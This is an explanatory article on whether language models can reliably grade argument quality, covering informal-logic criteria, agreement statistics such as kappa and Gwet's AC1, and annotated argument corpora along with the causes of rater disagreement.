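# Language models as graders of argument quality: reliability and the risk of capture

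## What argument quality means and how agreement is measured

Argument quality is how good an argument is, whichever side it takes. Teachers judge it in essays, and adjudicators in debating contests. Computational linguists have tried for years to automate this judgment, and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made this cheap enough for a newspaper to score every comment on its articles. A person gives the model an argument, some criteria and a scale, and the model returns a score.

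In this field, an argument is a claim (the conclusion) and the reasons offered for it (the premises). A rubric is the written criteria, scale and weights that a rater has to apply. A grader is a language model together with the instructions and scale it uses to score arguments. The value of a grader's score depends on what "good" means and how the score can be checked. Scholars had worked on both problems long before language models existed.

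### One argument, scored by hand

Take an invented argument about bus fares:

> The city should stop charging fares on its buses. Some low-income residents skip trips because they cannot afford the fare. Free buses would end traffic jams. The buses also got a fresh coat of paint last spring.

The first sentence is the conclusion and the other three are premises. A common way to judge such a text is to apply three tests. A premise is acceptable if it is worthy of being believed, and relevant if it bears on the conclusion. The premises are sufficient if, together, they are enough to draw the conclusion. The first two tests apply to each premise separately:

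| Premise | Acceptable? | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Some residents skip trips because of the fare | Yes | Yes |
| Free buses would end traffic jams | No | Yes |
| The buses have fresh paint | Yes | No |

The claim about traffic jams would matter a great deal if true, but the author gives no reason to believe it. The claim about the paint is true but irrelevant. Only the first premise is both acceptable and relevant, and it is not sufficient because it concerns only some residents, while the conclusion would abolish the fare for everyone. It would better support a discount for those residents. On a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), a fair rater might give the argument 2 for acceptability, 2 for relevance and 1 for sufficiency.

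Another fair rater might give it 3 for sufficiency. This rater takes the premises as given when asking whether they are enough, and if free buses really did end traffic jams, that would be a very strong reason to make them free. The first rater discounted the premise as unbelievable and then judged what was left. Both understood the text but interpreted "sufficient" differently, and they will keep disagreeing unless the rubric specifies which meaning to use.

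### Where the three tests come from

The tests come from informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies reasoning in ordinary language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, the field grew out of the 1960s, when students wanted courses about the issues of the day and teachers were dissatisfied with formal logic as a way to judge real arguments. Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair, at the University of Windsor in Canada, made it a distinct discipline. In their textbook *Logical Self-Defense* (1977), they set out acceptability, relevance and sufficiency as the requirements for a good argument.

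Formal logic has a stricter standard. An argument is sound if its premises are true and they guarantee the conclusion. Hardly any argument about bus fares could meet that standard, since new facts can always weaken the case. Johnson and Blair's criteria replace truth with acceptability, because truth is often unknown and may not even apply to a moral premise, and they replace strict deduction with relevance and sufficiency. The bus argument fails all three criteria, so it makes all three of the matching mistakes that Hitchcock (2014) lists in *Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation*: problematic premise, irrelevant reason and hasty conclusion.

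Many systems of informal logic adopted the tests, and critics objected to each of them. Thirty years on, Blair argued in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today* that they still have a place, though "in much-modified roles". Acceptability is the most open to criticism, because it depends on who has to accept the premise. Even small changes in wording can change which premises pass. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) used an expert definition under which a premise passes if the rater rationally thinks it true or sees no reason to doubt that it may be. For untrained students, they shortened this to reasons that "could be true". A claim that free buses would end traffic jams arguably fails the expert definition but passes the shorter one. Whether any such wording can be neutral between political camps is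 also disputed.

### Cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness

The three tests cover the logical side of an argument. People also argue to persuade and to settle disagreements, and an argument can do well or badly at either. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveys theories of all three aspects and merges them into one taxonomy, which a lot of later work on automatic scoring uses. The taxonomy has three main dimensions, eleven sub-dimensions and a score for overall quality.

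| Main dimension | Sub-dimension | An argument does well on it if |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency (logical quality) | Local acceptability | its premises are worthy of being believed |
| | Local relevance | its premises bear on the conclusion |
| | Local sufficiency | its premises together are enough to draw the conclusion |
| Effectiveness (rhetorical quality) | Credibility | it makes the author worthy of belief |
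| | Emotional appeal | the feelings it creates open the audience to the case |
| | Clarity | its language is correct, unambiguous and to the point |
| | Appropriateness | its style is in proportion to the issue and supports credibility and feeling |
| | Arrangement | it presents issue, arguments and conclusion in the right order |
| Reasonableness (dialectical quality) | Global acceptability | the audience accepts that these arguments deserve a hearing, and the way the author states them |
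| | Global relevance | it helps to resolve the issue |
| | Global sufficiency | it answers the objections one could expect |

Local tests of argument quality assess the link between an argument's premises and its conclusion, while global tests assess what the argument contributes to the wider debate. Suppose someone uses timetable records to prove that the city's buses run on time. The records are locally relevant to that conclusion. But in a debate about fares, the argument as a whole has almost no global relevance, because punctuality does not help anyone decide who should pay.

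Sufficiency also has a local and a global form. Suppose the writer of the bus argument drops the paint and the traffic jams, and adds that most riders on every route skip trips because of the fare and that a month without fares brought them back. The premises may now be locally sufficient. But the argument still fails on global sufficiency, because the writer doesn't explain how the city would replace the fare money, which is the first objection an opponent would raise. Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts score 304 arguments from online debate portals on a three-point scale. By majority score, 231 of them got the lowest mark for global sufficiency and only one got the highest, since few writers tried to rebut objections.

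A study that reports "sufficiency" without saying which kind could therefore mean two quite different things.

### Why a persuasive argument need not be cogent

An argument is effective if it persuades its audience or strengthens their agreement, which can happen for reasons that have little to do with its premises. For example, a commuter who spends an hour a day in traffic may find the bus argument's worst premise the most attractive. Fallacies persist because of this gap between persuasiveness and merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a view that they are patterns of argument that are more persuasive than their merit as evidence deserves.

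A logical, clear argument can also fail to persuade. Wachsmuth and colleagues give the example of an argument that everyone, murderers included, has an inalienable right to life, and that execution violates this right. They find the argument logical and clear, but a reader who is angry about a particular murder may still reject the first premise and remain unpersuaded. In everyday language, a "strong" argument can mean one that persuades people or one that should. Wachsmuth and colleagues left "strength" out of the taxonomy because it lacked a clear definition.

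In practice, the experts' ratings of cogency and effectiveness were strongly correlated, at .81 where 1 is a perfect correlation. This may be because good reasoning does persuade, at least in the eyes of people who study argumentation, or because raters form a single impression of a text and let it influence every score. The ratings are not enough to show which explanation is right. They also do not measure persuasion, because the experts estimated how effective each text would be and nobody checked whether it had changed a reader's mind. Seven years later, in *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models*, Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024) still considered the main obstacles in the field to be the variety of notions of quality and how subjectively people perceive it.

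### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or independent ratings of the same argument agree. Validity is how far a rating measures the quality it is said to measure. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, link each to a different kind of error. Random error makes scores vary from one rating to the next, which reduces reliability. Systematic error shifts scores in the same direction every time, which reduces validity but not reliability.

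A grader that awarded one point per hundred words would be perfectly reliable, because it would return the same score on every run, but the score would measure length rather than argument quality.

Real models come close to this kind of self-agreement. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Repeated runs of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, reached about .99, while the three human experts who had scored the same arguments reached .40. Because the model was compared with itself and the experts with one another, the model's higher score is not evidence that it was the better judge.

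Newer models have the same problem. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 21 models compare pairs of chatbot answers and showed each pair in both orders. Two of the models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test-retest reliability above .95, meaning they almost always repeated their verdicts. But they also favoured answers based on their position. An unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time across the two orders, and these two models' rates differed from that by 19 and 12.5 percentage points.

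Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested validity more directly by having seven models judge whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. They made small edits to each claim, some changing only its style, which shouldn't affect the verdict, and others changing how far it overreached, which should. Human annotators, not a model, decided which way each edit of the second kind should move the verdict. When the researchers set the models' thresholds to make them comparably stable, the models kept their verdict after 94.5% of the style edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. A model that never changed its verdict would score 100% on the first measure. This suggests checking argument graders by deleting the premise an argument depends on and seeing whether the score falls.

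Most studies use a simpler check and compare the model's scores with people's. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that this is only one kind of evidence for validity, and is no better than the human ratings behind it. If the raters disagreed with each other or misunderstood the criterion, it is unclear what a model that matches them is measuring. So the first thing to know about any set of human ratings is how far the raters agree, which can be measured in several ways.

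### Five ways to measure agreement

Two raters read 100 arguments and mark each one sufficient or not sufficient.

| | B: sufficient | B: not sufficient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sufficient | 80 | 7 | 87 |
| A: not sufficient | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

*Percent agreement* is the share of arguments on which the two raters gave the same answer, here 80 plus 6, or 86%. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't account for agreement by chance. Two people who called nearly every argument "sufficient" without reading them would also agree most of the time.

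*Cohen's kappa* is meant to correct for chance agreement. Its formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. To calculate pₑ, we assume that each rater answers at random but keeps the same overall proportions. Both would then say "sufficient" to the same argument with probability .87 × .87 and "not sufficient" with probability .13 × .13, which adds up to .774. Chance alone would thus yield 77% agreement, so the raters could exceed it by at most 23 percentage points. They exceeded it by about 9, which gives κ = (.86 − .774) / (1 − .774) = .38.

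*Krippendorff's alpha* applies the same idea to disagreement. The formula is α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled together. Here that is 1 − .14 / .227, or .38 again. Alpha and kappa are nearly equal when two raters give yes-or-no answers, but alpha also handles more than two raters and graded scales, on which 1 versus 3 is a worse disagreement than 2 versus 3. Wachsmuth and colleagues chose it for those reasons.

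*Gwet's AC1* uses kappa's formula but estimates chance agreement differently. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) assumes that raters are certain about some cases and guess on the rest, and that a guess is equally likely to pick either answer. Guessing would therefore split the answers evenly, so the more lopsided the answers are, the less guessing there can have been. Gwet estimates the share of cases that involve guessing as 4 × .87 × .13, or .45. Half of those will end in agreement by luck, which makes the chance term .226. AC1 is then (.86 − .226) / (1 − .226) = .82.

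*Rank correlation* measures whether two raters put arguments in the same order, regardless of how high or low they score them. Spearman's version replaces scores with ranks and correlates the ranks. Kendall's compares the number of pairs of arguments that the raters put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. If an expert gives five arguments 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of ten and a grader gives them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, even though they never gave the same score. This is fine for sorting comments from best to worst, but if comments scoring below 5 are deleted, the grader would delete two that the expert would keep. Some studies therefore report both rank correlation and a measure of agreement on the scores themselves. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), on answers to the Thai bar exam, reports a weighted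 kappa (which treats near misses leniently) of .71 among its three models and a Spearman correlation of .73, which suggests that the models used the scale at much the same level.

### Why .38 and .82 can describe the same raters

Kappa is .38 and AC1 is .82 only because they use different chance terms, .774 for kappa and .226 for AC1. The chance terms differ this much because the raters give one answer far more often than the other. The second column below keeps agreement at 86% but makes the answers even, with 43 arguments that both raters accept and 43 that both reject. In the third column, rater A's answers are unchanged, and rater B marks every argument sufficient without reading it.

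| | Original raters | Even split | B always says "sufficient" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 86% | 86% | 87% |
| Cohen's kappa | .38 | .72 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | .38 | .72 | −.06 |
| Gwet's AC1 | .82 | .72 | .85 |

When the answers are evenly split, all the chance-corrected measures agree. Statisticians call the low value in the first column the kappa paradox. Gwet gives a more extreme example, in which two raters agreed on 94% of 125 cases but got a slightly negative score on a close relative of kappa. Gwet regards this as a defect, because raters who agree so often have plainly understood each other. AC1 is the more sensible measure of how often two raters will give the same answer.

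In the third column, a rater who reads nothing gets a higher AC1 than one who tried, and only kappa and alpha reveal the problem. Kappa and alpha are also low in the first column, because the raters disagreed about most of the arguments that either of them considered insufficient. Between them, the two raters marked 20 of the 100 arguments as insufficient, but they agreed on only 6 of those. An AC1 of .82 does not reflect this disagreement, which matters to anyone who wants a grader to find weak arguments.

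Verbal labels make the problem worse. Many researchers use bands that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists these bands and notes that Landis and Koch admitted they were arbitrary. Under them, .38 is "fair" agreement and .82 is "almost perfect". The bands do not suit AC1, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing AC1 values with kappa values.

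Two studies that use the same statistic may still not be comparable. In Gwet's model, two raters who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of arguments, regardless of how many are truly sufficient. If half the arguments are sufficient, kappa and AC1 are both .64. If nine in ten are, kappa drops to .39 and AC1 rises to .74, although the raters are just as accurate. Equally skilled raters can therefore get different agreement figures on polished essays than on random comments.

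Other measures of reliability also depend on how much the graded answers differ. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists and found that 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong. Zhu then simulated a judge with that error rate and varied only how much the answers differed. A standard reliability coefficient, which reflects how consistently checklist items separate good answers from bad, ranged from .01 to .68.

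Raw agreement is also an unsafe basis for comparing studies. Norman and colleagues calculate that a model with "85% agreement" with people on MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot answers, has a kappa of only about .48. Only part of that drop comes from correcting for chance, because the percentage leaves out cases that people called a tie.

Studies should publish the full table of answers, or at least raw agreement alongside a chance-corrected figure, and report how the answers were distributed. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports percent agreement, kappa and AC1 together because kappa fell to exactly 0 wherever one annotator gave the same answer throughout. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) adds raw agreement to alpha and kappa for the same reason. If a study gives only one number, readers should check which statistic it is and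 what share of the arguments got the most common answer before comparing it with a number from another study.

### Capture

Agreement statistics do not test whether the rubric is sound. Raters who apply the same biased criteria can agree on every argument, and a language model that follows those criteria will agree with them.

Capture means that a scoring system serves the views or interests of those who control it while they present it as neutral. Those who could capture it are the rubric-setter, who decides the criteria, weights and instructions; the company that makes the model; the platform that displays the scores or ranks by them; and the state, if it commissions or regulates the system.

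## Collections of rated arguments and how far their raters agree

Every test of a grader needs a corpus of arguments that people have already scored. Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) counted 103 corpora of argument quality in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, but studies of language models keep using the same few.

| Corpus | What people rated | Who rated it | What they had to decide |
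|---|---|---|---|
| Dagstuhl-15512 | 320 debate-portal arguments | Three experts; later also crowd workers and students | A score from 1 to 3 on each of 15 dimensions |
| UKPConvArg | 16,081 pairs of debate-portal arguments | Crowd workers, five per pair | Which argument is more convincing |
| ArgQ-Rank-30k | About 30,000 short arguments | Crowd workers | Whether a speaker should use the argument, yes or no |
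| GAQCorpus | About 5,300 texts from debate forums, question-and-answer forums and reviews | Linguists and crowd workers | Four scores on a five-point scale |
| Webis-ArgQuality-20 | 1,271 arguments in 13,952 pairs | One crowd worker per pair | Which argument is better on logic, rhetoric and dialectic |

### Three experts and 304 arguments

Wachsmuth and colleagues built Dagstuhl-15512 to try out their taxonomy. The texts come from debate portals, websites where users argue over issues such as a ban on plastic water bottles. For each side of 16 issues, the researchers took the five arguments that crowd workers had ranked as most convincing and five more from the rest of the ranking, so the corpus is probably better argued than an ordinary comment section. Three experts scored the 304 of the 320 texts that they all accepted as arguments.

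Before that, seven of the paper's authors had rated 20 comments as a pilot, with an alpha of at most .22 on any dimension. They discussed the results, rewrote the guidelines and chose three people to rate the corpus. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues write that the three were chosen because they agreed in the pilot, but Wachsmuth and colleagues give availability as the reason. The reason matters because choosing raters who agree inflates the measured agreement. In the pilot, the three closest raters on each dimension reached alphas between .23 and .60, compared with at most .22 for all seven.

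*Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) reports that these three raters co-wrote the paper that set out the taxonomy. Even if nobody selected them for agreement, they were at least as likely as anyone to apply its definitions consistently.

| Dimension | Alpha, all three experts | Alpha, closest pair of experts | Same score from all three | Alpha, crowd average against expert average |
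|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | .38 | .44 | 40% | .27 |
| Local acceptability | .33 | .46 | 27% | .49 |
| Local relevance | .41 | .47 | 33% | .42 |
| Local sufficiency | .27 | .44 | 37% | .18 |
| Effectiveness | .33 | .45 | 42% | .13 |
| Credibility | .23 | .37 | 38% | .41 |
| Emotional appeal | .21 | .26 | 43% | .45 |
| Clarity | .25 | .35 | 29% | .42 |
| Appropriateness | .17 | .36 | 17% | .54 |
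| Arrangement | .26 | .39 | 27% | .53 |
| Reasonableness | .45 | .50 | 41% | .33 |
| Global acceptability | .39 | .44 | 32% | .54 |
| Global relevance | .26 | .42 | 22% | .44 |
| Global sufficiency | .17 | .27 | 45% | −.17 |
| Overall quality | .44 | .51 | 44% | .43 |

For each dimension, Wachsmuth and colleagues reported agreement only between the two experts who agreed most, so their figures are higher than those for all three experts, which Mirzakhmedova and colleagues calculated later.

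Global sufficiency and appropriateness both have an alpha of .17, but for different reasons. The experts gave identical scores on global sufficiency more often than on any other dimension, mostly because they rated nearly every argument low. But they disagreed about which few arguments were better. On appropriateness, they gave the same score to only one argument in six.

Wachsmuth and colleagues defend the corpus by pointing out that at least two of the three experts agreed on 87.5% to 98% of the arguments, depending on the dimension. That standard is easy to meet by chance. If three people picked scores from 1 to 3 at random, all three would differ in 6 of the 27 possible combinations, so at least two would agree 78% of the time.

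### The same arguments, rated by students and crowd workers

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues had 108 undergraduates rate the Dagstuhl arguments, using simplified definitions. The students' overall alpha was .37, close to the experts' .40. But where an argument had more than three student ratings, the researchers kept only the three that agreed most. Romberg and colleagues included every student's ratings and got alphas of only .20 to .23 on cogency, effectiveness, reasonableness and overall quality.

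Students and experts agreed even less with each other. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues put the combined alpha at .25, and when all the students are included it falls to between .10 and .13 on the four main scores. That is lower than the figure for either group alone, so the two groups differ from each other more than their members differ among themselves. The disagreement can't be attributed to expertise alone, because the students worked from different definitions and some rated the wrong set of arguments.

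In *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, a companion to the taxonomy paper, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) had 102 crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, rate the same 304 arguments. Each argument got ten ratings. The average crowd score agreed with the average expert score at .43 for overall quality, and the researchers concluded that the crowd handles the task almost as well as experts do. But when Romberg and colleagues compared the crowd workers' individual ratings rather than their averages, they found an alpha of just .14 for overall quality. This means one worker's rating is a poor guide to another's, even though the average of ten comes fairly close to the experts' average.

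Five ratings per argument are not enough to give a reliable average. Wachsmuth and colleagues split the ten ratings of each argument into two groups of five and compared each group's average with the experts' average. On cogency, agreement with the experts was .38 for one group and .05 for the other, so collecting only five ratings could have produced either result.

On global sufficiency, the crowd's average ratings agreed with the experts' average ratings less than expected by chance (−.17). Crowd workers also chose "cannot judge" more often on this dimension than on any other.

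### Asking which of two arguments is better

Choosing between two arguments is easier than scoring one, so Ivan Habernal and Iryna Gurevych built UKPConvArg from pairs and asked only which argument was more convincing. *UKP Convincing Arguments v1* contains all 16,081 pairs, a ranking of 1,052 arguments calculated from them, and a cleaned set of 11,650 pairs that the researchers used in their experiments. The cleaning removed more than a quarter of the pairs, and if those were the ones people disagreed on, the task is easier for a model tested on the rest than it was for the human raters.

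Habernal and Gurevych also asked crowd workers why they preferred an argument, without giving them any criteria, and sorted the answers into 17 reasons. Because Dagstuhl-15512 reuses these arguments, Wachsmuth and colleagues could check whether the workers' preferences matched the experts' scores. On the 736 pairs in both corpora, the workers' preferences had a Kendall rank correlation of .64 with the experts' scores for overall quality. Ignoring ties, the experts gave the argument the workers preferred a higher score about 82% of the time. When workers called an argument abusive, the experts never rated it above the other argument in the pair on global acceptability, although only 34 pairs carried that label.

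People who agree poorly when they score arguments can agree much better on which of two arguments is stronger. But a preference does not show how good either argument is, and judgments of which is "more convincing" mix persuasiveness with merit.

Webis-ArgQuality-20 also uses pairs, but its raters judged logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality separately. *Webis Argument Quality Corpus 2020* (2020) reports about 42,000 judgments, three for each of the 13,952 pairs. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns these judgments into a strength score for each argument. An argument with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 three times out of four.

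Only one crowd worker judged each pair, so nobody can calculate how far the raters agreed. According to Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, the corpus's creators instead required that clients had accepted at least 95% of each worker's past work. This may keep out people who click at random, but it doesn't show whether two careful workers would make the same choice. Each argument appears in about 22 pairs, so one worker's slip won't change its score much, but a standard shared by most of the workers would, whether or not anyone else would accept that standard.

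ArgQ-Rank-30k, which Gretz and colleagues built at IBM in 2020, returns to rating single arguments but asks only one yes-or-no question, whether the rater would recommend that a friend use the argument unchanged in a speech. The score is the share of people who say yes, adjusted for how reliable each rater seems. This is cheap enough for 30,000 arguments, but it measures how many people would recommend an argument, not how good each of them thinks it is. Romberg and colleagues list Gretz and colleagues among the many researchers who attribute modest agreement to the subjectivity of the task.

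### Simpler criteria do not always help

Anne Lauscher and colleagues tried to make the Dagstuhl criteria easier to use when they built GAQCorpus, described in *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020). In pilot studies, four raters with advanced degrees in linguistics had trouble telling the 15 dimensions apart. The researchers kept only cogency, effectiveness, reasonableness and overall quality, turned the rest into questions to guide the raters, and used a five-point scale. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) reports that GAQCorpus was, at its release, the largest English corpus with scores grounded in argumentation theory.

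Agreement was still low. On the 538 texts that both experts and crowd workers rated, Romberg and colleagues found alphas of .18 to .27 among the experts and .15 to .17 among the crowd workers. The Dagstuhl experts agreed more, even though they rated more dimensions, but they rated different texts on a scale with fewer points, so the comparison doesn't prove that the simplification failed.

Raters have agreed well on at least one of the same criteria. Stab and Gurevych (2017), in *Recognizing Insufficiently Supported Arguments in Argumentative Essays*, had three people decide whether the premises in a paragraph of a student essay were sufficient for its claim. The raters first practised on 20 arguments and resolved their disagreements. They then agreed 91% of the time on 433 new arguments, with an alpha of .77. The Dagstuhl experts reached an alpha of .27 on local sufficiency, although both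 studies took their definition from Johnson and Blair.

Several things could explain the gap. Stab and Gurevych asked for a yes-or-no judgment, their raters trained together, and student essays follow a predictable pattern. The guidelines also seem to have given raters something close to a rule, for example that one case is not enough to support a general claim. Such a rule makes agreement easier but may cover only part of what sufficiency means.

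### How political scientists score debate

Political scientists developed their own way of scoring arguments to study deliberation, the exchange of reasons through which people try to reach decisions together. Their standard instrument is the Discourse Quality Index, which Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003 and based on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of fair discussion. Trained coders apply it to one speech, or part of a speech, at a time.

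| Dimension | What the coder judges |
|---|---|
| Participation | Whether the speaker can take part freely |
| Level of justification | How fully the speaker gives reasons, from bare assertion to several linked premises |
| Content of justification | Whose interests the reasons appeal to, with the common good at the top |
| Respect for groups | Whether the speaker disparages, merely mentions or affirms the groups affected |
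| Counterarguments | Whether the speaker ignores, acknowledges or seriously answers the other side |
| Constructive politics | Whether the speaker looks for a compromise |

Level of justification is close to cogency, and the counterarguments dimension is close to global sufficiency. The other dimensions assess conduct and political ideals as well as reasoning. A speaker who argues well for farmers' interests scores lower on content of justification than one who appeals to the good of the whole country, and theorists dispute whether that is fair. *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models* (Liu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, dropped content of justification partly for this reason.

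Liu and a second coder independently applied three of the dimensions to 200 contributions to debates in the UK House of Commons. Their agreement, measured with a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses, was .94 for respect for groups, .78 for level of justification and .48 for counterarguments. These figures are not comparable with the alphas above, but both sets of results suggest that readers find it especially hard to agree on whether someone has properly answered the other side. Counterarguments had the lowest AC1, and global sufficiency had one of the two lowest alphas among the Dagstuhl experts.

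*Automatedly Measuring Deliberative Quality* covers 3,862 YouTube and Twitter comments responding to American television news and news satire. Coders agreed on whether a comment was rational 70% of the time, but alpha was only .23. Together, these figures imply that coders would have agreed about 61% of the time by chance. The reliability figure covers only whether a comment contained reasoning or background information, which is not a demanding definition of rationality. Outside evidence was a third sign of rationality, but it was too rare for the researchers to check agreement on it.

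The same coders reached an alpha of .67 on incivility. People can largely agree on which comments are rude, but they agree much less on which are reasoned, which is what an argument grader has to judge.

### Whose judgments the corpora contain

Of the 103 corpora that Romberg and colleagues reviewed, 89 include English, 13 include German and 4 include French. No other language appears in more than two. The texts come from social media in 20 corpora, debate portals in 19 and student essays in 12. Only four corpora cover comments on news articles, and six cover political debate. The topics are often standard questions from debating websites, such as evolution versus creation. A grader that does well on these topics may do worse on a small-town planning dispute, where judging a premise requires local knowledge.

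Little is known about the raters. Forty-five of the corpora come with no information about their raters' backgrounds. Three include raters' political views, and five include raters' stances on the issue. Five used raters chosen to balance characteristics such as politics or gender, or to represent a country's population. More than half of the corpora with manual ratings used students and researchers, typically from computer science or computational linguistics. In three corpora, the creators excluded raters who disagreed too much with the others, which makes agreement look higher and the group more uniform.

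Deciding what a corpus measures also takes judgment. Romberg and colleagues had three members of their team assign ten papers to categories of argument quality. The three agreed perfectly on which papers concerned cogency, but their average agreement across all 23 categories was .52 on a multi-rater version of kappa.

### Why raters disagree

Vague criteria explain some of the disagreement. Stab and Gurevych found that the essays that divided their raters often contained a claim with a word like "can". "Television can harm children's communication skills" needs only one good example, but raters who overlooked the "can" demanded more. Words such as "many" caused similar trouble, because nobody had specified how many that meant. Better guidelines could fix both problems. Argument length also contributed to the disagreement. One rater rejected far fewer arguments than the others, and the ones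 this rater accepted tended to have many premises.

Discussion among raters also improves agreement. For *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues hired a small group of raters for ten weeks, refined the definitions with them during training, and then met them weekly to discuss difficult comments. Compared with an earlier crowd-rated set, alpha rose from .19 to .63 for curiosity. Constructiveness, the quality closest to good reasoning, improved least, from .31 to .44. The two sets contained different comments, so the method may not account for all of the rise. Raters who meet every week may also adopt a shared habit that outsiders would reject. None of the raters in this study who described their politics placed themselves in the centre or on the right.

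Carelessness can hardly explain why three experts disagreed about how to apply a taxonomy they had helped write, though it surely matters among crowd workers, who earned ten cents per rating in the Dagstuhl study. Some of the experts' disagreement was about strictness. They gave one argument for banning plastic water bottles effectiveness scores of 3, 2 and 1, and the strictest of them also scored it lower on several other dimensions. Researchers can correct for a rater who is always one point harsher, but not for raters who put the arguments in a different order.

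Raters also hold different beliefs. Someone who thinks bottled water is safer than tap water will accept premises that others reject, and so will judge the argument differently even under identical criteria. One of Schmer-Galunder and colleagues' raters found it "very difficult to remain unbiased" about far-right politics, and another knew too little about Canadian politics to follow some of the comments. Among the Dagstuhl experts, local acceptability, which asks directly whether a premise is believable, does not have the lowest alpha, which suggests that beliefs were not the main cause of their disagreement. But three researchers from the same field probably share many beliefs, so this is weak evidence about the public.

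Finally, raters may understand the criteria and share the facts but still hold different standards. One reader wants an argument to answer every serious objection, while another is satisfied if it makes one point well. More precise wording would only impose one of these standards on everyone. However, there is some evidence of common ground, as people often gave the same kind of reason for their choices without any instructions. Of the 736 pairs that UKPConvArg shares with Dagstuhl-15512, 536 carry the label that the better argument had more details, facts or examples, or deeper reasoning.

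Vague criteria are the best-supported explanation for disagreement between raters, because agreement tends to rise when researchers make the criteria clearer. It is unknown how much of the remaining disagreement comes from error, from raters' beliefs or from their different standards. Romberg and colleagues do not separate error from legitimate differences in their analysis, but they take the low agreement among the Dagstuhl experts as a sign that much of the disagreement is legitimate. Researchers could test for error directly by having the same people rate the same arguments again some weeks later. Raters who disagree because their standards differ would repeat their earlier ratings, and careless raters would not.

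### Averaging the ratings or keeping them all

Most researchers combine the ratings of an argument into one score. This works well if disagreement is random error, because the errors tend to cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in test theory, estimates the reliability of the average of *k* ratings as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the reliability of a single rating. With the crowd workers' alpha of .14 for overall quality as a rough value of *r*, the average of five ratings has a reliability of .45, and the average of ten has .62. Averaging also gives users the single ranking they usually want, for example to sort comments on a website.

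Averaging scores is misleading when the disagreement between raters isn't random. Suppose half the raters give the argument for free buses a 3 because they find its premises obvious, and the other half give it a 1 because they find them absurd. The average is 2, although nobody thinks the argument is middling. Adding raters would make that average more stable without making it more meaningful, and a different mix of raters would change it. Using the majority's score instead would discard the minority's view.

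When the three experts gave an argument in Dagstuhl-15512 three different scores, Wachsmuth and colleagues suggest using 2 as the final score. For appropriateness, this affects 38 arguments, about a fifth of those with a final score of 2. Someone who sees only the final scores can't tell these arguments from ones the experts agreed were average.

Romberg and colleagues therefore want researchers to keep each rater's label and to train models that predict the spread of opinion, or the judgment of a particular group. This approach, known as perspectivism, would let a grader report that an argument divides readers. But it needs many more ratings, from people chosen to represent a population, and it works best with personal details such as their politics, which puts their privacy at risk. With only a few raters from each group, a model can learn one person's quirks as the group's view. Treating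 every label as a perspective also means including careless labels.

These are good reasons to use individual labels cautiously, but not to discard them, because nobody can recover individual ratings from an average. Yet only 24 of the 103 corpora include individual labels. Whether to average should depend on the purpose. Averaging makes sense when raters are applying a clear rule and sometimes make mistakes, but it misleads when different groups of raters read the argument differently.

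### What it means to match "the human score"

The low agreement limits how well any grader can score on these corpora. Under the theory behind the Spearman–Brown formula, a grader's expected correlation with a set of ratings cannot exceed the square root of their reliability. A model that had perfectly learned whatever the crowd workers have in common would correlate at about .37 with a single worker's ratings of overall quality, and at about .79 with the average of ten workers' ratings. A study that compares the second figure with the agreement between individual workers will make the model look superhuman, when much of the difference comes from averaging.

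A fairer test is to set one rater aside, average the others' ratings, and check whether the model's ratings or the excluded rater's are closer to that average. Even then, the model's ratings can be closer just because they are less erratic than a person's.

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues compared models with three experts only on arguments to which all three had given the same score, which left 122 arguments for cogency and 53 for appropriateness. This is a reasonable way to get a clear target, but it excludes the arguments that people find hard to judge, and those may be the ones that matter most in a public debate.

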